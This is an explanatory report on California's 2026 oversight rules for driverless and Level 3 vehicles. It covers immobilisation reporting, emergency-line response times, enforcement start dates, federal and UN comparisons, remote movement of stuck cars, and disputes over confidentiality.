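The rules replace California's old reports on disengagements, which recorded every time a test car's automation was switched off, with reports on more serious events, including immobilisations. For each immobilised car, the company must report:

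- the date, time, coordinates and vehicle identification number
- the speed limit, and how many minutes the car stood still before a person drove it
- what the company tried first, and how the car finally left
- whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, a police or fire station, an emergency scene or a railway
- whether other cars from the same company blocked a lane within 50 metres at the same time.

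These details would have answered many of San Francisco's questions after the blackout, but only for about 4% of Waymo's stoppage events, because a car that eventually drives on by itself does not count as immobilised.

The reporting form is slightly inconsistent with the definition of an immobilised car. It lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as one way such a car might have left, but a car that moves off on such a command may not count as immobilised. The department would capture many more failed exchanges if it required companies to report those cases. A simpler rule would cover every stop in a traffic lane that lasts more than two minutes, however it ends.

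Carmakers with Level 3 systems must separately report each time a driver took over because of a serious system failure. This could produce the first regular count of such takeovers among ordinary owners in the state. The reports don't have to include takeover times, so they won't show how close the drivers came to running out of time.

### Start dates and the missing compliance data

1 July 2026 is almost certainly the date from which police could issue notices of noncompliance, the driverless equivalent of a traffic ticket. The department's rules give that date, as does Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, but the California State Assembly gives 1 January.

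| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Power to restrict a company's fleet, area or hours | On adoption, 28 April 2026 |
| 30-second answers, voice link, geofencing and notices of noncompliance | 1 July 2026 |
| Monthly immobilisation reports for driverless test cars | 120 days after the rules took effect, or late August 2026 |
| Quarterly immobilisation reports for commercial services | First report covers July to September 2026 |

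Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026) confirms that the emergency provisions came into force on 1 July. The date in the last row follows from the reporting calendar in California DMV (2026), under which the first report covers the first full calendar quarter after the rules took effect. The rules list 30 September as a filing date, but that is also the last day of the quarter, so companies may reasonably file by 31 December instead.

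By early December 2026, neither the state nor the companies appeared to have published any compliance figures. The stranding in the Presidio, three days after the 30-second duty began, would have been a good test of the rule, but nobody has released the dispatchers' waiting times.

The quarterly reports won't fill this gap, because they don't cover telephone calls. A company has to certify that it answers within 30 seconds, and AB 1777 bars the department from renewing, reinstating or expanding a permit without that certificate. A commercial permit has no expiry date, so in practice the check comes when a company wants to expand. A growing company therefore has a strong reason to certify, but the certificate is only a promise. Cities could measure the answer times by timing their own calls.

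A notice of noncompliance carries no set penalty, and the California State Assembly points out that police have no clear way to confirm that a company has forwarded the notice to the department. However, the department can now shrink a company's fleet or restrict its hours. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke the permit. A moderate penalty that the department is willing to use may deter companies more than a severe one it seldom imposes.

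### Texas, Congress and the United Nations

Texas also tightened its rules in 2026, requiring licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A plan could have helped the officers in Austin reach Waymo's staff sooner, but it would not have made the cars follow hand signals. A deadline is also easier to enforce than a plan, because anyone can measure whether it was met.

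No federal rule yet sets comparable duties, and NHTSA's July letter to developers was a warning. The bill Kevin Mullin introduced that month would extend California's approach nationwide. According to Fischer, it would require companies to run a 24-hour emergency line with a 30-second response time and to comply within two minutes with geofencing notices, which could last up to 72 hours. Companies that failed to meet these requirements would face civil penalties. The bill would also give NHTSA two years to write minimum standards for emergency scenes. Those standards would matter most, because they could cover what the car does as well as how fast someone answers the phone.

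Federal law could also weaken California's rules. NHTSA regulates vehicle design, and Inside Global Tech warns that federal law may override the state's requirements for a voice link and for a light that shows when the software is driving. The duty to staff a telephone line looks safer because it concerns operations, not design. Fischer reports that the US transportation secretary has asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. Companies reasonably object to following different rules in each state, and firefighters would also benefit from a single procedure. But if Congress removed the state rules before NHTSA had written its own, emergency crews would lose the 30-second guarantee.

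For cars with drivers, the most specific requirements come from UN Regulation 157. The table compares the eight requirements with the closest rule.

| Requirement | Closest rule | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Allow time for slow drivers | UN Regulation 157: normally ten seconds | Any test with slow drivers; California sets no minimum |
| Announce doubt early | California: owners of Level 3 cars must receive an explanation of the system's limits | Doubt about a particular object; all Level 2 cars |
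| Say the most urgent thing first | None | The wording and order of messages |
| Confirm understanding | UN Regulation 157: attention check | What the driver has understood; read-back on emergency calls |
| Keep a safe fallback | Both: the car must be able to stop without the driver's help | Keeping emergency routes clear after the stop |
| Staff for simultaneous demand | California: 30-second emergency line and a description of staffing | Surge tests; deadlines for answering cars and passengers |
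| Let people at the scene direct or move the car | California: voice link, remote control duty, override if the car has one | Reliable response to hand signals |
| Record every exchange | California: sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision | Calls, requests, answers and stops without a collision |

None of these rules covers the order of messages, doubt about a particular object or a full record of exchanges. The record matters most, because without it regulators can't tell whether companies meet the other requirements. California's regulators can ask a company for audio and video of a traffic stop, or for information about an encounter with an emergency crew, but they can get only what the company has kept.

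The other large gap is that California's rules cover only Levels 3 to 5, not Level 2. They would not have applied to the Level 2 Fords that hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, even if the crashes had happened in California.

### Fewer requests or more people

Waymo's main remedy after the blackout, fewer requests for confirmation, also keeps working if the mobile network fails. San Francisco's officials want emergency capacity that grows with the fleet, and the July stranding in the Presidio supports their case because it had a different cause. Software also makes correlated mistakes, so every car in the fleet may misjudge the same kind of junction on the same evening, when a person looking at the scene might have noticed the problem.

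The dispute is easier to settle if we consider the cars' requests separately from the emergency telephone line. Requests can rise by hundreds within minutes, so hiring enough people to handle them is expensive, and it is better to reduce the number of requests. The telephone line handles far fewer calls, with San Francisco's dispatchers making 31 in about five hours during the blackout.

Suppose 20 calls arrive at random in the busiest hour, and each occupies an agent for four minutes on average. The standard formula for call centres, known as Erlang C, gives these results:

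| Agents reserved for the line (illustrative) | Callers who wait more than 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 5 | Under 1% |

Keeping five agents on duty around the clock takes about 21 full-time employees, who could do other work between calls if they can drop it immediately. Five times as many calls would need only about 13 agents on duty, because a larger team can better handle calls that happen to arrive close together. A company with thousands of cars can afford this staffing, so a long wait on its emergency line is hard to excuse, even in a disaster.

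### Whether a fast answer is enough

Even when a company answers the telephone within 30 seconds, its vehicle may still block the road. During the blackout, Waymo took the call about the delayed ambulance but still had to send a team to the car.

The law and the department's rules differ on who must answer the call. Under AB 1777, the person who picks up must have the power to immobilise the car, let an official move it or make it move. The department's rules require only that the company has staff with that power, so an agent could pick up after 20 seconds, put the caller on hold for a specialist and still comply.

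Companies have a reasonable argument for the looser version. An agent who takes details quickly can pick out the most urgent calls and pass them to a small group of specialists. Many calls, such as a request to avoid a street, don't require anyone to move a car. But when a car does need to move, a dispatcher who reaches an agent who can't move it gains little, and may be worse off if the quick answer delays the decision to send a tow truck.

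The word "or" creates another loophole. Read literally, the law would let a company comply even if its staff can only immobilise a car, which is no use when the car has already stopped in front of an ambulance. The legislature presumably meant that staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it or let the official drive it, whichever the official needs. Waymo says its remote staff advise the software rather than control the car, and it is unclear whether advice that the software may reject counts as making a car move. If the software rejects the advice, the company can comply only by letting the official drive.

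Regulators could reduce the ambiguity by measuring how long the caller waits to reach a person, and how long it takes before the car moves or the agent says it can't move. If the agent says so early, firefighters can push the car aside or choose another street.

### Moving cars from a distance

If staff could drive any stuck car remotely, firefighters would seldom have to leave an emergency to move one. Critics point to the risk of hacking and the delay in the connection. California allows remote driving but has stricter requirements for it than for remote advice. A remote driver needs a permit from the department and must have held a licence for three years.

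Delays and hacking are both less dangerous at very low speeds. With a delay of half a second, a car at Tesla's limit of 10 mph travels 2.2 metres before it responds to a remote driver. At 2 mph, the speed of Waymo's tool for reaching the hard shoulder, it travels 45 centimetres. A sensible compromise would let staff move only a stationary car, at walking pace and for a short distance, with its automatic braking still on. A hacker could still use the car to block a street, but would find it much harder to cause a serious crash. Walking pace doesn't protect someone trapped underneath, as the Cruise crash showed, so staff should first check with a person at the scene. Remote movement also fails whenever the connection does, so it can't replace controls that a firefighter can use by hand.

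Geofencing carries a similar risk that has had less attention. Officials can send geofencing messages by ordinary telephone or email, so an impostor might clear driverless cars from a district or strand their passengers. California requires commercial operators to meet current industry standards against cyber-attacks and false commands to the vehicle, but neither the law nor the rules specify how to check that a geofencing message is genuine. Companies could call back on a known number, although that would use up some of the two minutes.

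### Public data or trade secrets

Waymo fears that publishing figures on its remote staff would help competitors. When the department was writing its rules, commenters had similar worries about confidentiality if outside experts reviewed their safety evidence, Inside Global Tech reports, and the department answered that contracts would protect confidentiality. Cities respond that they have to plan for emergencies on streets where these cars operate, and can't do so if only the state and the companies see the data.

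The rules do not settle the dispute. A company that claims confidentiality must mark the information, justify each redaction and supply a redacted version, which the public may be able to obtain under the state's records law. How much the public learns from the immobilisation reports will therefore depend on how strictly the department examines those justifications.

Companies have a good case for keeping some of this information confidential. The situations that trigger a request for help could reveal the software's weaknesses to a competitor that may have spent far less on testing. The case is much weaker for the time, place and length of a stop, which anyone on the street can observe, and for how long a dispatcher waited, since the city was on the call. Regulators could publish those figures for every company and keep the reasons for each request confidential.
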